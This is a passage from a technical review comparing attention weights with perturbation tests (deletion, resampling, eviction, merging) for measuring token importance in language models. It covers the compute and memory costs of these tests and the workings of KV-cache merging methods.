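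Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention until the predicted class changed. If attention identifies the items behind a decision, this should take few removals. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order, but usually more than the gradient order. In every model that mixed information across words or sentences before the attention layer, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

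The amount of mixing between words also made a large difference. In recurrent models that attended to individual words, changing the prediction often required removing a large share of the words. It took far fewer removals when each vector contained information only from nearby words, and fewer still when there was no mixing. Without mixing, attention did about as well as the gradients or better.

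### Changing the weights but not the words

Jain and Wallace also tested whether a different set of attention weights would have produced a different prediction. In one film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave the review a 1% probability of being positive. Another set of weights, concentrated on "was", produced the same probability. More generally, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the new weights were almost as different from the originals as possible.

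This test changes the attention weights but leaves the words in place, so it does not measure token sensitivity. Moving a share $\delta$ of the attention from item $i$ to item $j$ changes the layer's average by $\delta(v_j - v_i)$, where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the vectors being averaged. If the recurrent network has made these vectors similar, large changes in the weights can have little effect on the output. The test therefore shows that the output may not depend on the exact weights, but it does not show which words the output depends on. In the diabetes records, where a few words clearly indicate the condition, changing the weights did change the predictions for patients who had it.

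In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to this test. Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A two-class classifier also reduces the text to a single number, and many different weighted averages of 179 vectors give the same number.

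They also tested whether the models needed attention at all. Setting all the weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. If equal weights work almost as well as the learned ones, it is unsurprising that other weights do too. The score fell more on the diabetes records, from 0.775 to 0.706.

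Next, they trained complete models to reproduce the original predictions with different attention weights. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. The two models' attention weights diverged by 0.405 on average, out of a maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace's conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form. Models with different attention can make nearly the same predictions, but their attention differs less than the search for each text had suggested.

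Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights learned by a recurrent model and used them as fixed weights in a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On IMDB, the simpler model's F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the recurrent model's weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different attention weights. The recurrent model's weights evidently favored words that help predict the class. But a word can help predict the class without having much effect on a particular model's output, for instance if other words carry the same information.

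Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on if the explanation must be faithful (accurately describe how the model reached its prediction) or only plausible to a reader. An attention score that replaces a perturbation test must be faithful, so the weak correlations and the removal results are the more relevant part of the dispute.

### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

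Attention weights may agree with measured sensitivity better or worse in current models than in the classifiers of 2019. In those classifiers, the recurrent network could carry information between words without the attention layer, and some models worked almost as well with equal attention weights. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through the attention heads, which should tie their weights more closely to the output.

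But a transformer also mixes information in every layer, and it has many attention heads instead of one set of weights. Some of these heads attend to sinks or work against the model's answer. Serrano and Smith explicitly left open whether their results apply to models with several heads or to self-attention, in which the tokens of a text attend to each other. The 2019 results therefore identify possible causes of disagreement, but their correlations are weak evidence of how large the disagreement is in a current language model.

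### Average attention in language models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared attention with deletion when they introduced ContextCite, the method that fits a surrogate model to random deletions. They used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on three tasks: answering questions about a Wikipedia article, answering questions that require several documents, and summarizing news. Each task had up to 1,000 examples. For every sentence of a response, they ranked the sentences of the context by an attention score:

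$$\tau_s = \sum_{i \in s}\ \sum_{t \in R} \bar\alpha_{ti}$$

Here $s$ is a context sentence, $R$ is the response sentence, and $\bar\alpha_{ti}$ is the attention weight averaged over all heads and layers. One test of the attention scores deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. Another used the linear datamodeling score to measure how well the attention scores predicted the effects of random deletions.

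The attention score did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B, though ContextCite needed at least 32 extra runs per response. On Phi-3-mini, the attention score did poorly. The tasks and deletion tests were the same for both models, so the difference must come from the models or the responses they wrote. Someone who tested only Llama-3-8B would have overestimated how well the attention score works elsewhere.

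An average over all heads works well only if the other heads don't outweigh the useful ones, and that balance could vary from model to model. The comparison doesn't show whether this is the cause. In an example from Phi-3.5-mini, a related model, Cohen-Wang and colleagues later found that one head attended to the field-goal distances needed for the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated text.

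ContextCite also did better than the simpler methods, including average attention, in further tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B. Cohen-Wang and colleagues left attention rollout and some other methods out of their main comparison because they found them less effective.

### Attention and occlusion in long reasoning

Kolawole and Smith used occlusion to label individual tokens in a model's reasoning, counting a token as important if overwriting a 32-token window around it changes the answer. They correlated these labels with several signals from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

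Cumulative attention is H2O's score, the total attention a token has received so far. Attention entropy is high when attention is spread evenly over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few. Hidden-state change is the distance between the residual streams of two successive tokens at the same layer:

$$g_\ell(t) = \lVert h_t^\ell - h_{t-1}^\ell \rVert$$

Key variance measures how much the numbers in a token's key vary. The table gives the rank correlations for two sets of competition mathematics problems. A strong negative correlation is as useful as an equally strong positive one, because an eviction method can reverse the ranking.

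| Signal | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative attention | +0.050 | −0.011 |
| Attention entropy | +0.176 | −0.139 |
| Hidden-state change, layer 10 | +0.141 | +0.120 |
| Hidden-state change, layer 21 | −0.109 | −0.227 |
| Key variance | +0.214 | −0.022 |
| Standard error | 0.113 | 0.354 |

Cumulative attention has the weakest correlation on both datasets, and Kolawole and Smith conclude that hidden-state change follows importance more closely. The ranking is much less certain than the table may suggest. Tokens in the same text are not independent, so the standard errors depend on the number of texts, which was effectively 78 for MATH-500 and 8 for AIME 2024. On MATH-500, the 95% interval for cumulative attention runs from about −0.17 to +0.27 and contains every other correlation in the column. On AIME 2024, the interval is wide enough to include both strong positive and strong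 negative correlations. Since all the signals come from the same texts, a paired comparison might separate them better.

The low correlations also have a maximum below 1, because the labels only distinguish important from unimportant tokens and so contain many ties. If a fifth of the tokens are important, a score that ranks all of them above the others has a rank correlation of only about 0.69. A correlation of 0.05 is still very low compared with that maximum.

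Smoothing over 64 tokens raised the correlation for layer 10 on MATH-500 from 0.041 to 0.141, perhaps because the labels describe windows rather than single tokens. Token position also complicates the comparison, because early tokens have had more time to accumulate attention and hidden-state change drifts up or down during generation. Kolawole and Smith warn that a correlation calculated over whole texts can therefore make a signal look better at ranking tokens than it is.

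On GSM8K, a set of easier school mathematics problems, 352 effectively independent texts reduced the standard error to 0.053. Attention entropy had a correlation of −0.313 on GSM8K and +0.176 on MATH-500, a difference of about four standard errors. The correlation for key variance also changed sign, from +0.214 on MATH-500 to −0.261 on GSM8K. The GSM8K solutions are shorter as well as easier, so the cause is unclear. A score chosen because it worked on one type of problem may tend to rank tokens in the wrong order on another.

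### Heads that concentrate on certain sentences

Single heads might do better than a total over all heads. Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that repeatedly return to a few sentences of a model's reasoning, which they call receiver heads. They used ten mathematics problems that the 14-billion-parameter model solved 25% to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 texts had an average of 144 sentences. For each of the model's 1,920 heads, the procedure was as follows:

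1. Average the attention weights between the tokens of each pair of sentences.
2. For each sentence, average the attention it receives from later sentences at least four sentences away.
3. Calculate the kurtosis of these averages, which is high if a few sentences receive far more attention than the rest.
4. Average the kurtosis over the texts and select the 16 heads with the highest values.

The same heads tended to stand out across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between their kurtosis on one half of the problems and on the other. The 16 receiver heads also favored similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But randomly chosen heads averaged 0.45, so much of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. Some of it may come from position, which Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge also affects their receiver-head results.

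They compared receiver-head attention with their resampling test. The table shows the result alongside the agreement between resampling and their blocked-attention test, which hides a sentence from all later tokens.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Blocked attention and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
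| Blocked attention and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

Attention thus agreed with resampling about as well as another perturbation test did. The comparison is not exact, because the receiver heads give each sentence one score, while blocking measures the effect of one sentence on another. But if two direct tests of sensitivity also agree poorly, the low correlation with attention can't be due entirely to attention. If half the variation in the resampling results were sampling noise, a true correlation of about 0.31 would appear as 0.22.

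Indirect effects may explain why the figure is higher for nearby sentences. Only resampling includes the effects a sentence has through the new text the model writes, and Bogdan and colleagues expect these to matter less over short distances.

One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model was initially on course to answer 20, four for each digit, but the correct answer is 19 because the first binary digit would be a zero. In resampling, the turning point was sentence 13, where the model chose to convert the number to decimal. Receiver heads attended most to sentences that began a calculation or stated a key result. When the researchers blocked attention, the strongest effects were between the early answer of 20 and the later sentences identifying and explaining the discrepancy. Many of the sentences involved also received high attention from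 receiver heads, though this is only one example.

Disabling the receiver heads reduced the model's accuracy more than disabling random heads did. This suggests that the receiver heads contribute to the reasoning, but it doesn't show that each sentence they attend to is important.

### Similar attention, different outcomes

The studies discussed so far rank parts of the same text. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) instead compares how much attention an instruction receives when the model follows it and when it doesn't. The instructions told the model not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most strongly inclined to say the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average of 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, while "do not" received 0.6% in both. These weights were almost no help in predicting whether the model would follow the instruction.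 They are averages over heads, though, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted into a model's context. Only one changed the model's behavior, but two of the others received more attention. Attention followed how surprising the inserted words were. The attention comparison used 36 matched cases and averaged attention over the heads of one layer, so it can't rule out a closer connection between attention and behavior elsewhere in the model.

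### Why the results differ

Part of the variation comes from the size of the unit. A score for a sentence adds up many token weights, so random errors partly cancel. Deleting a whole sentence also removes some of the words that would help the model guess each other. If a tester deletes only "York" from "New York", the model can often guess the missing word, so the word's measured sensitivity is low whatever its attention weight. Single words are difficult for other methods too. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to words instead of sentences, its linear datamodeling scores were lower, possibly because words depend on each other more strongly.

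However, adding up weights can favor a long sentence just because it has many tokens, while averaging them per token can favor a short sentence with one heavily attended word. Neither choice is right for every test. The attention studies also differ in which heads they include, from all of them in ContextCite's comparison to fewer than 1% in the work on receiver heads.

Basu and Chakraborty switched from deleting tokens to replacing them and found that the choice of perturbation can affect the measured agreement as much as the choice of attention score. A low correlation with one perturbation test therefore doesn't rule out a useful correlation with another.

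A score can rank tokens well without measuring the size of their effects. In Serrano and Smith's tests, the item with the largest weight usually mattered more than a random one, but the difference was often close to zero. A ranking may be enough to choose which of two passages to show a reader as the likelier source. An eviction method that must determine how many tokens it can safely discard also needs the effect sizes, which the attention weights in those tests did not provide.

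## What each measurement costs during inference

Attention scores agree only partly with perturbation tests, so the main argument for using them is that they need less compute. How much compute they save depends on which test they replace and on whether the software that runs the model makes its attention weights available.

### Counting the tokens to process

A common rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Under this rule, the computation needed for a leave-one-out test on a given model is proportional to the number of tokens the model processes. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the rule to compare ways of reducing that computation.

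Suppose a prompt has 8,000 tokens, divided into 400 sentences of 20 tokens, and the response has 500 tokens. Computing the log-probability of the response takes one forward pass over all 8,500 tokens, which we call a scoring pass. A simple leave-one-out test over tokens needs 8,000 scoring passes, each with one prompt token removed, and processes about 68 million tokens in total.

Much of this work is repetition. If the tester deletes token 5,000, the keys and values of the first 4,999 tokens stay the same. The tester can save these in the KV cache during the first run and process only what comes after the deletion. For token $i$, that leaves $8000-i$ prompt tokens and the response:

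$$\sum_{i=1}^{8000} (8000 - i + 500) \approx 36 \text{ million}$$

This takes as much computation as about 4,200 scoring passes. Leaving out one sentence at a time requires only 400 tests, which process 1.8 million tokens in total, equivalent to about 210 scoring passes.

Reusing the cache gives the same scores, apart from rounding errors. Liu and colleagues calculate that it should halve the computation, but they measured a speed-up of only 1.6 times. One reason may be that their formula leaves out the question and the response, which the model has to process again in every test because they come after the context.

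Random deletions take less compute because one run tests many sentences at once. ContextCite needs at least 32 random versions of the context, however many sentences it has. If the tester masks the missing sentences, the model still processes the full text, so 32 versions take 32 scoring passes. If the tester deletes them, each version has about 4,000 prompt tokens, and the total compute falls to that of about 17 scoring passes. Reusing the cache hardly helps here because, on average, only one sentence comes before the first gap. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried up to 256 versions, which improved the scores. In this example, 256 versions would take as much compute as about 135 scoring passes, not much less than leaving out every sentence in turn.

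Testing an eviction takes less compute than testing a deletion because eviction leaves the later cache entries unchanged. Once the model has processed the prompt, it only has to process the 500 response tokens for each test, with one cache entry hidden. Testing all 8,000 tokens this way takes about as much compute as 470 scoring passes, and testing the 400 sentences takes about as much as 24. A merge test on the cache takes about as much compute as an eviction test, but there are many more possible pairs than single tokens.

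### Computation, delay and repeated tests

The rule of thumb leaves out the work of comparing queries with keys and averaging the values, which grows with the number of earlier tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, this attention work adds about 14% to a pass over 8,500 tokens and equals all the other work combined in a pass over roughly 60,000. For a long prompt and a short response, reusing the cache saves about half of the other work but only a third of the attention work, because it skips the early tokens, which attend to the fewest others.

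Token counts also predict running time poorly when some methods generate text and others only score it. Kolawole and Smith measured an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 GPU. It took 0.67 seconds to process 8,192 tokens in one pass, and about 0.038 seconds to generate a single token with a cache of that length. Generation is much slower per token because the GPU has to load the whole model from memory at every step. At these speeds, generating the 500-token response takes 19 seconds, about as long as 27 scoring passes.

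By the same estimate, the 32 random deletions take about 11 seconds, less time than generating the response. Leaving out each sentence in turn takes about two and a half minutes, and leaving out each token in turn takes about 50 minutes. These speeds come from a research library, and a production system would probably score and generate faster.

These are times for one GPU running one test after another. Leave-one-out tests don't depend on each other's results, so with 400 GPUs, a tester could score all 400 sentences in about the time of one pass. The total computation and most of the bill would stay the same. Running the tests together on a single GPU saves less time, since one pass over thousands of tokens already keeps it busy.

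One set of tests measures sensitivity at every step of a finished response, because each scoring pass gives the probabilities of all 500 response tokens. An eviction method needs sensitivity measurements while the model is still generating, so it would have to repeat the tests. Running the 32 random deletions before every new token would add about 11 seconds to a step that normally takes 0.038 seconds, so the response would take an hour and a half.

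Repeating the leave-one-out test over prompt tokens at every step would mean processing about 17 billion tokens, the equivalent of 2 million scoring passes. The tester could avoid most of this processing by keeping a separate cache for each altered prompt and extending it one token at a time. But each token takes up 0.125 MiB of cache in this model, so the caches would fill nearly 4 TiB even if they shared their unchanged beginnings.

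### Testing groups first

Finding the important parts of a text before testing single sentences can reduce the number of tests. Liu and colleagues delete one paragraph at a time, keep only the few with the largest effects, and then delete one sentence at a time from this shortened context.

If the 400 sentences form 40 paragraphs and the tester keeps four, the first round processes 176,000 tokens and the second about 37,000. The two rounds together take about as much compute as 25 scoring passes, instead of 210.

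The method assumes that the effect of deleting a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences separately. In tests with Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, the two had a correlation of 0.97. A few paragraphs with very large effects can dominate such a correlation, so the match may be less close for the others. This matters little if the aim is to find the most important sentences.

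Repeated information is a more serious problem, as in any leave-one-out test. When two paragraphs state the same fact, the first round can discard both, and the second round can likewise give scores near zero to two sentences that state the same fact within a paragraph. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before the test.

*TracLLM* (2025) also uses a search to reduce the number of perturbation tests on long contexts, but Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) report in *AttnTrace* that it still took more than 100 seconds per example to find malicious text that had changed a model's output. Their own method, which scores the text by attention, took about 10 seconds. That time includes more than one forward pass because the method runs the model on several random parts of the context.

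### Using a smaller model

Running the tests on a smaller model also reduces computation. The large model writes the response, and the smaller one measures how the log-probability of that response changes with each deletion. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about a ninth of the computation of a 70-billion-parameter one. In the example, using the smaller model and testing paragraphs first would reduce the total computation to about three of the large model's scoring passes.

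On HotpotQA, sentence scores from Llama 8B had a correlation of 0.94 with those from Llama 70B. Even a model with 1 billion parameters reached 0.88. Llama 8B can also be used to select which sentences to test with Llama 70B. Its ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of those that stood out in Llama 70B's scores. The contexts averaged about 41 sentences, so only about a quarter of them would have to be tested with the larger model.

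Liu and colleagues evaluated combinations of these techniques on three question-answering datasets with about 1,000 examples each. For each example, they used a statistical outlier test to find the sentences or paragraphs with unusually large leave-one-out scores in the 70-billion-parameter model, then measured how highly each faster method ranked them. The fastest combinations were more than 300 times faster than the full leave-one-out test and about 30 times faster than generating the response, which implies that the full test takes around ten times as long as generating the response.

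For Llama 70B, no other method tested was more accurate and also needed less computation. These methods included attention weights summed over all heads and layers, gradients, text similarity and ContextCite. The comparison favors methods that approximate leave-one-out, because accuracy was measured against leave-one-out scores and ContextCite estimates a different quantity.

HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences that support each answer. The accelerated method agreed with these labels about 10% less than the full test did, but it ran 300 times faster.

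The result for attention weights depended on the model, as it had in the ContextCite study. When Liu and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with Qwen 2.5 72B, attention scored about 10 points higher than it had with Llama 70B, and their own techniques no longer offered a better combination of speed and accuracy. Replacing a small Llama model with Mistral 7B made the scores somewhat less accurate, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Mistral's different training.

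### A number of runs that doesn't grow with the prompt

Liaw and colleagues prove that, under an assumption they call stability, the number of runs needed to estimate every token's leave-one-out result doesn't have to grow with prompt length. They let each token be partly hidden, on a scale from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully hidden), and write the model's output as a power series in these values. Stability means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, however long the prompt is.

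If so, their algorithm estimates all the results with an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with 99% probability, from a number of runs proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. A proof shows that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can reduce the number of runs by more than a constant factor, unless the prompt is so short that testing every token takes fewer runs.

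The algorithm first computes the gradient, which gives the first-order term for every token at once. It then estimates the higher-order terms by measuring how the gradient changes along random directions. Stability limits the total size of these terms, so only about $1/\varepsilon$ tokens can have large ones. The algorithm tests those tokens directly.

Most of these runs take more compute than a scoring pass because they compute gradients and higher derivatives, and they also require access to the model's internals. Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, where the terms shrank in a way consistent with stability. They did not show that larger models behave the same way.

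### When only the text is available

Some providers let users see a model's text but not its probabilities. Sampled responses vary by chance, so *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares many responses for each version of a prompt.

Measuring a word's sensitivity involves replacing it with several close substitutes, one at a time, and sampling a set of responses for each. Another model turns every response into a vector that represents its meaning. The word's score is the average distance between the responses to the original prompt and those to the altered ones, after subtracting the variation within each set. Shuffling the responses between the two sets hundreds of times and recalculating the distance tests whether a difference could be due to chance.

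One of their prompts, about an executive accused of insider trading, has 32 words and four punctuation marks, and the method tests all 36. With three substitutes for each and the code's default of 40 responses, the test needs 4,320 responses in addition to the 40 for the original prompt. If every response reaches the maximum length of 256 tokens, the model generates about 1.1 million tokens to test a two-sentence prompt.

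For the 8,000-token prompt, the same settings would require 960,000 responses, or 480 million generated tokens. Replacing whole sentences, with one substitute each, would reduce the number of responses to 16,000. These could all be generated in parallel, but the user would still pay for each one.

Using fewer samples makes the results less reliable. When Rauba and colleagues ranked words by sensitivity for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation between the two rankings fluctuated with few responses per prompt and stabilized as they added more. In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. The researchers take this as evidence that the model was stable, but the sample may have been too small to detect a real effect.

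Testing an open model in place of the closed one would be much cheaper. Wang and colleagues suggest this in *AttnTrace* for people investigating an attack on a model whose internals they can't access. But the two models' scores may differ. Rauba and colleagues compared seven models' word scores and found rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.44, with only 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sampling noise lowers these figures, and each model was judged on its own responses. Liu and colleagues found much closer agreement when related models scored the same response.

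### Why fused kernels don't store attention weights

A model computes attention weights whenever it runs, but most current software never stores them. A simple attention routine writes the full table of weights to the GPU's main memory, then reads it back to compute a weighted average of the value vectors. Moving this much data is slow, so a fused kernel such as FlashAttention combines the steps and keeps the intermediate results in the chip's small, fast memory.

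The kernel works through the keys in blocks. For each query, it keeps the largest match so far, $m$, the sum of the exponentials, $\ell$, and the sum of the values multiplied by those exponentials, $u$. When a new block raises the largest match to $m'$, the kernel updates both sums:

$$\ell \leftarrow e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_i e^{x_i - m'}, \qquad u \leftarrow e^{m-m'}u + \sum_i e^{x_i-m'}v_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the scaled match for token $i$ in the block. After the last block, the head output is $u/\ell$. The result is the same as with ordinary attention, but the kernel never produces the finished weights, because the denominator $\ell$ isn't final until the kernel has processed every key.

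An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per attention weight, storing the full table for every head takes 8.6 GB for a prompt of 2,048 tokens and 137 GB for one of 8,192 tokens, because memory grows with the square of the prompt's length.

### Measured costs of reading the weights

These estimates closely match Kolawole and Smith's measurements. At 2,048 tokens, a pass that returned the weights used 8.4 GB more memory than a FlashAttention pass and took 1.7 times as long. At 8,192 tokens, the pass that returned the weights ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU, while FlashAttention could process 65,536 tokens on the same type of GPU.

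The close match suggests that the software kept the tables of all 32 layers until the end of the pass. Attention scores don't require this, because a program could add up each layer's weights and then discard the table, reducing the memory needed at 8,192 tokens from 137 GB to about 4 GB at a time. The pass would still be slower than with FlashAttention, but the limit of 8,192 tokens applies to the standard way of reading the weights, not to every method.

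During decoding, each request has only one new query per step, so its attention weights form a single row per head. The table compares the time of one decoding step on a 40 GB GPU with and without returning these weights.

| Requests at once | Cached tokens per request | Returning the weights | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 36.0 ms | 37.9 ms |
| 1 | 16,384 | 50.4 ms | 40.2 ms |
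| 8 | 4,096 | 80.1 ms | 36.2 ms |
| 8 | 8,192 | Out of memory | 52.8 ms |
| 32 | 1,024 | 83.8 ms | 39.0 ms |
| 32 | 2,048 | Out of memory | 56.0 ms |

When the model processed one request at a time, returning the attention weights caused no delay up to 8,192 cached tokens. Complete runs on competition mathematics problems, also with one request at a time, gave a similar result. H2O, which needs the attention weights, generated 27.2 tokens per second, compared with 26.9 for Kolawole and Smith's method, which uses FlashAttention. The model without eviction generated 19.9 because its cache kept growing.

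With several requests at once, the version that returned the weights was up to 2.2 times slower and ran out of memory first. The weights are too small to cause all of this, since one step produces only about 0.13 GB of them for eight requests with 8,192 cached tokens each. Most of the extra time and memory must come from other parts of the simpler routine, or from how the benchmark filled the cache. A specially written kernel might therefore return the weights during decoding with much less extra time and memory.

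Kolawole and Smith searched the code of version 0.11.2 of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and found no decoding routine that returns attention weights. The only mention of such an option was in an old component for processing images. An eviction method that needs the weights can't run in vLLM without changes to its attention kernel, which someone would have to write and maintain.

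Memory also limits how many requests a server can handle at once. Kolawole and Smith estimate that an 80 GB GPU running this model has about 56 GiB left for the cache, enough for 14 requests of 32,768 tokens each. Storing attention weights leaves less memory for the cache, so the server can handle fewer requests.

### Recomputing only the weights that matter

Most uses require only a small part of the table. Attributing a response to its prompt requires the rows for the response tokens, and an eviction method such as SnapKV uses only the most recent queries. Software can run FlashAttention normally and compute these rows separately, since the keys are already in the cache.

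Kolawole and Smith use this approach in their eviction method, EpiKV. Every 128 decoding steps, if the cache has exceeded its limit, the method takes the following steps:

1. Take the stored residual streams of the last eight tokens at one layer.
2. Multiply them by that layer's query matrices to recover the queries, and add the position encoding.
3. Match the queries against the layer's cached keys and apply the softmax.
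4. Average the resulting weights over the eight queries and all the heads.

With 8,000 cached tokens, this calculation takes about 5% of the arithmetic of a single decoding step, spread over 128 steps. The method generated 26.9 tokens per second with the calculation and 26.2 without it, so any slowdown was too small to measure. The calculation used about 0.6 GB of additional memory.

The recomputed weights can differ slightly between programs, and small differences can change the ranking. Kolawole and Smith compared the average weights from vLLM with those from their research code at the first eviction on one problem. The two sets were almost proportional, with a cosine similarity of 0.993, but their rank correlation was only 0.38, and only 65% of the top 512 tokens were the same. Many tokens probably had nearly equal weights, so tiny errors could reorder them. On 100 problems, accuracy was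 about the same with both programs.

EpiKV also scores tokens by changes in the residual stream, which requires no attention weights. Computing that score inside vLLM still slowed generation by 7% to 14%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests.

Recomputing the attention weights from all 500 response tokens to the prompt, in every head, takes about 1% of the arithmetic of a scoring pass. It can take a larger share of the time, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed less than half the time of a forward pass in their work on attribution with attention. A score that sums over every query, like H2O's, takes more computation to recover because the software must compute the whole table of attention weights, even if it works in blocks and keeps only the sums.

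### Costs for the worked example

The table gives the approximate computation each method requires beyond generating the response, for the 8,000-token prompt and 500-token response. One scoring pass processes 8,500 tokens.

| Method | Cost | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out each token, reusing the cache | 4,200 scoring passes | Effect of deleting each token on the response's log-probability |
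| Leave out each sentence, reusing the cache | 210 scoring passes | The same for each sentence |
| Evict each token from the cache after prefill | 470 scoring passes | Effect of losing each token's own cache entries |
| 32 random versions of the context | 32 scoring passes with masking, 17 with deletion | Average effect of each sentence when about half of the others are missing |
| Paragraphs first, then sentences | 25 scoring passes | Effects of sentences in the most important paragraphs, within a shortened context |
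| The same with a model a ninth of the size | 3 scoring passes of the large model | The smaller model's estimate of those effects |
| Liaw and colleagues' algorithm | Depends on the permitted error, not on the prompt's length | Estimated effect of hiding each token, if the model is stable |
| Replace each token and sample text | 960,000 generated responses | Change in the meaning of the responses when a close substitute replaces the token |
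| Recompute attention from the response to the prompt | 0.01 scoring passes of arithmetic, more in running time | Attention weights for each head, with no effect on the output measured |

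## Testing a merge instead of a deletion

A merge test can rank tokens very differently from a deletion test, because merging tokens does harm only if the model's performance depends on distinguishing them. Merging a token with another may do little harm even if deleting it would do a lot.

### How merging works

Many merging methods build on one designed for image models. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small patches and treats each patch as a token. *Token Merging* (2022) introduced a method called ToMe, which removes a fixed number of tokens, $r$, in every layer:

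1. After the attention heads have run, put the tokens alternately into two groups, A and B.
2. Link each token in A to the token in B with the most similar key, measured by the cosine between the keys.
3. Keep the $r$ links with the highest similarity and drop the others.
4. Replace the tokens joined by each remaining link with their average, weighted by size. A token's size is the number of original tokens it already represents.
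5. Put the two groups back together and continue with the feed-forward network.

In the next layer, the merged token would normally compete in the softmax as a single token and lose part of the attention that its originals received separately. ToMe corrects for this by adding the logarithm of the size $n_i$ to the token's attention logit, which is its scaled match with the query:

$$\alpha_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} + \log n_i\right) = n_i \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

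A token of size 3 thus gets the same weight as three separate copies of it.

Models that generate text can't merge tokens this freely while processing a prompt. A token that combined positions 5 and 900 would give the positions between them information about later text. Methods for language models therefore usually merge keys and values in the KV cache after prefill, when every new query comes after all the cached tokens.

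### Merging identical tokens

In the earlier example of repeated information, a head gave a weight of 0.45 to each of two tokens with the same value $v$, and the remaining 0.10 to the other tokens, whose average value was $u$. The table compares four changes to the cache, assuming the two tokens also have identical keys.

| Change | New head output | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the two, with the size correction | $0.90v + 0.10u$ | 0 |
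| Merge the two, without the correction | $0.82v + 0.18u$ | $0.08(v-u)$ |
| Evict one | $0.82v + 0.18u$ | $0.08(v-u)$ |
| Evict both | $u$ | $0.90(v-u)$ |

Attention ranks both tokens far above all the others, and evicting both would ruin the output. But merging them doesn't change the output for this query or any later one, as *KeepKV* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also points out. Without the size correction, merging identical tokens is the same as evicting one of them.

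Identical keys are enough for an exact merge. Every query then gives the two tokens equal weights, which has the same effect as giving the average of their values the combined weight. If the keys differ, the weights $a_i$ and $a_j$ can differ too. For two tokens of equal size, and assuming that the merged entry keeps their total weight, the head output changes by

$$o - o_{\text{merge}} = \frac{a_i - a_j}{2}\,(v_i - v_j)$$

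A merge is therefore harmful when a query gives one token much more weight than the other and their values differ. Suppose two tokens hold the numbers for two different names, and a later query gives them weights of 0.9 and 0. Evicting the second token would not affect this query's output, but merging the two shifts it by $0.45(v_i - v_j)$, which moves the first token's contribution halfway towards the wrong number.

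If no value vector is longer than $C$, the shift from a merge is at most $|a_i - a_j|\,C$, so low attention weights still guarantee a small change. High weights are even less informative than they are for deletion, because the shift depends on the difference between the two weights, which can be small even when both are high.

The merged entry doesn't always keep the total weight. Averaging two keys also averages their matches with the query, and the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. If the scaled matches are 2 and 0, the original tokens contribute $e^2 + e^0 = 8.4$ to the softmax's denominator. The merged entry contributes only $e^1 = 2.7$, or 5.4 with the size correction. Tian and colleagues call this loss "attention sag". Their method stores the size and rescales the merged key so that the head output stays exactly the same for one chosen query.

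For later queries, the method needs a prediction of the attention that the tokens would have received. If each prediction is off by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$, and neither merged token's value is further than $\gamma$ from any other value, then the output shifts by less than

$$\frac{2\varepsilon(1+\varepsilon)}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}\,\gamma$$

An error of 10% allows a shift of $0.27\gamma$. Above about 24%, the bound exceeds $\gamma$ and is no longer useful, because the output can't move further than $\gamma$ under these conditions.

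### Why repeated words differ in the cache

A word that appears twice in a text rarely has identical cache entries. Most current language models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so a query's match with a word depends on how far back the word is. Values are not rotated, but from the second layer onwards they contain information from the surrounding text, so "bank" after "river" and "bank" after "savings" have different values as well as different keys.

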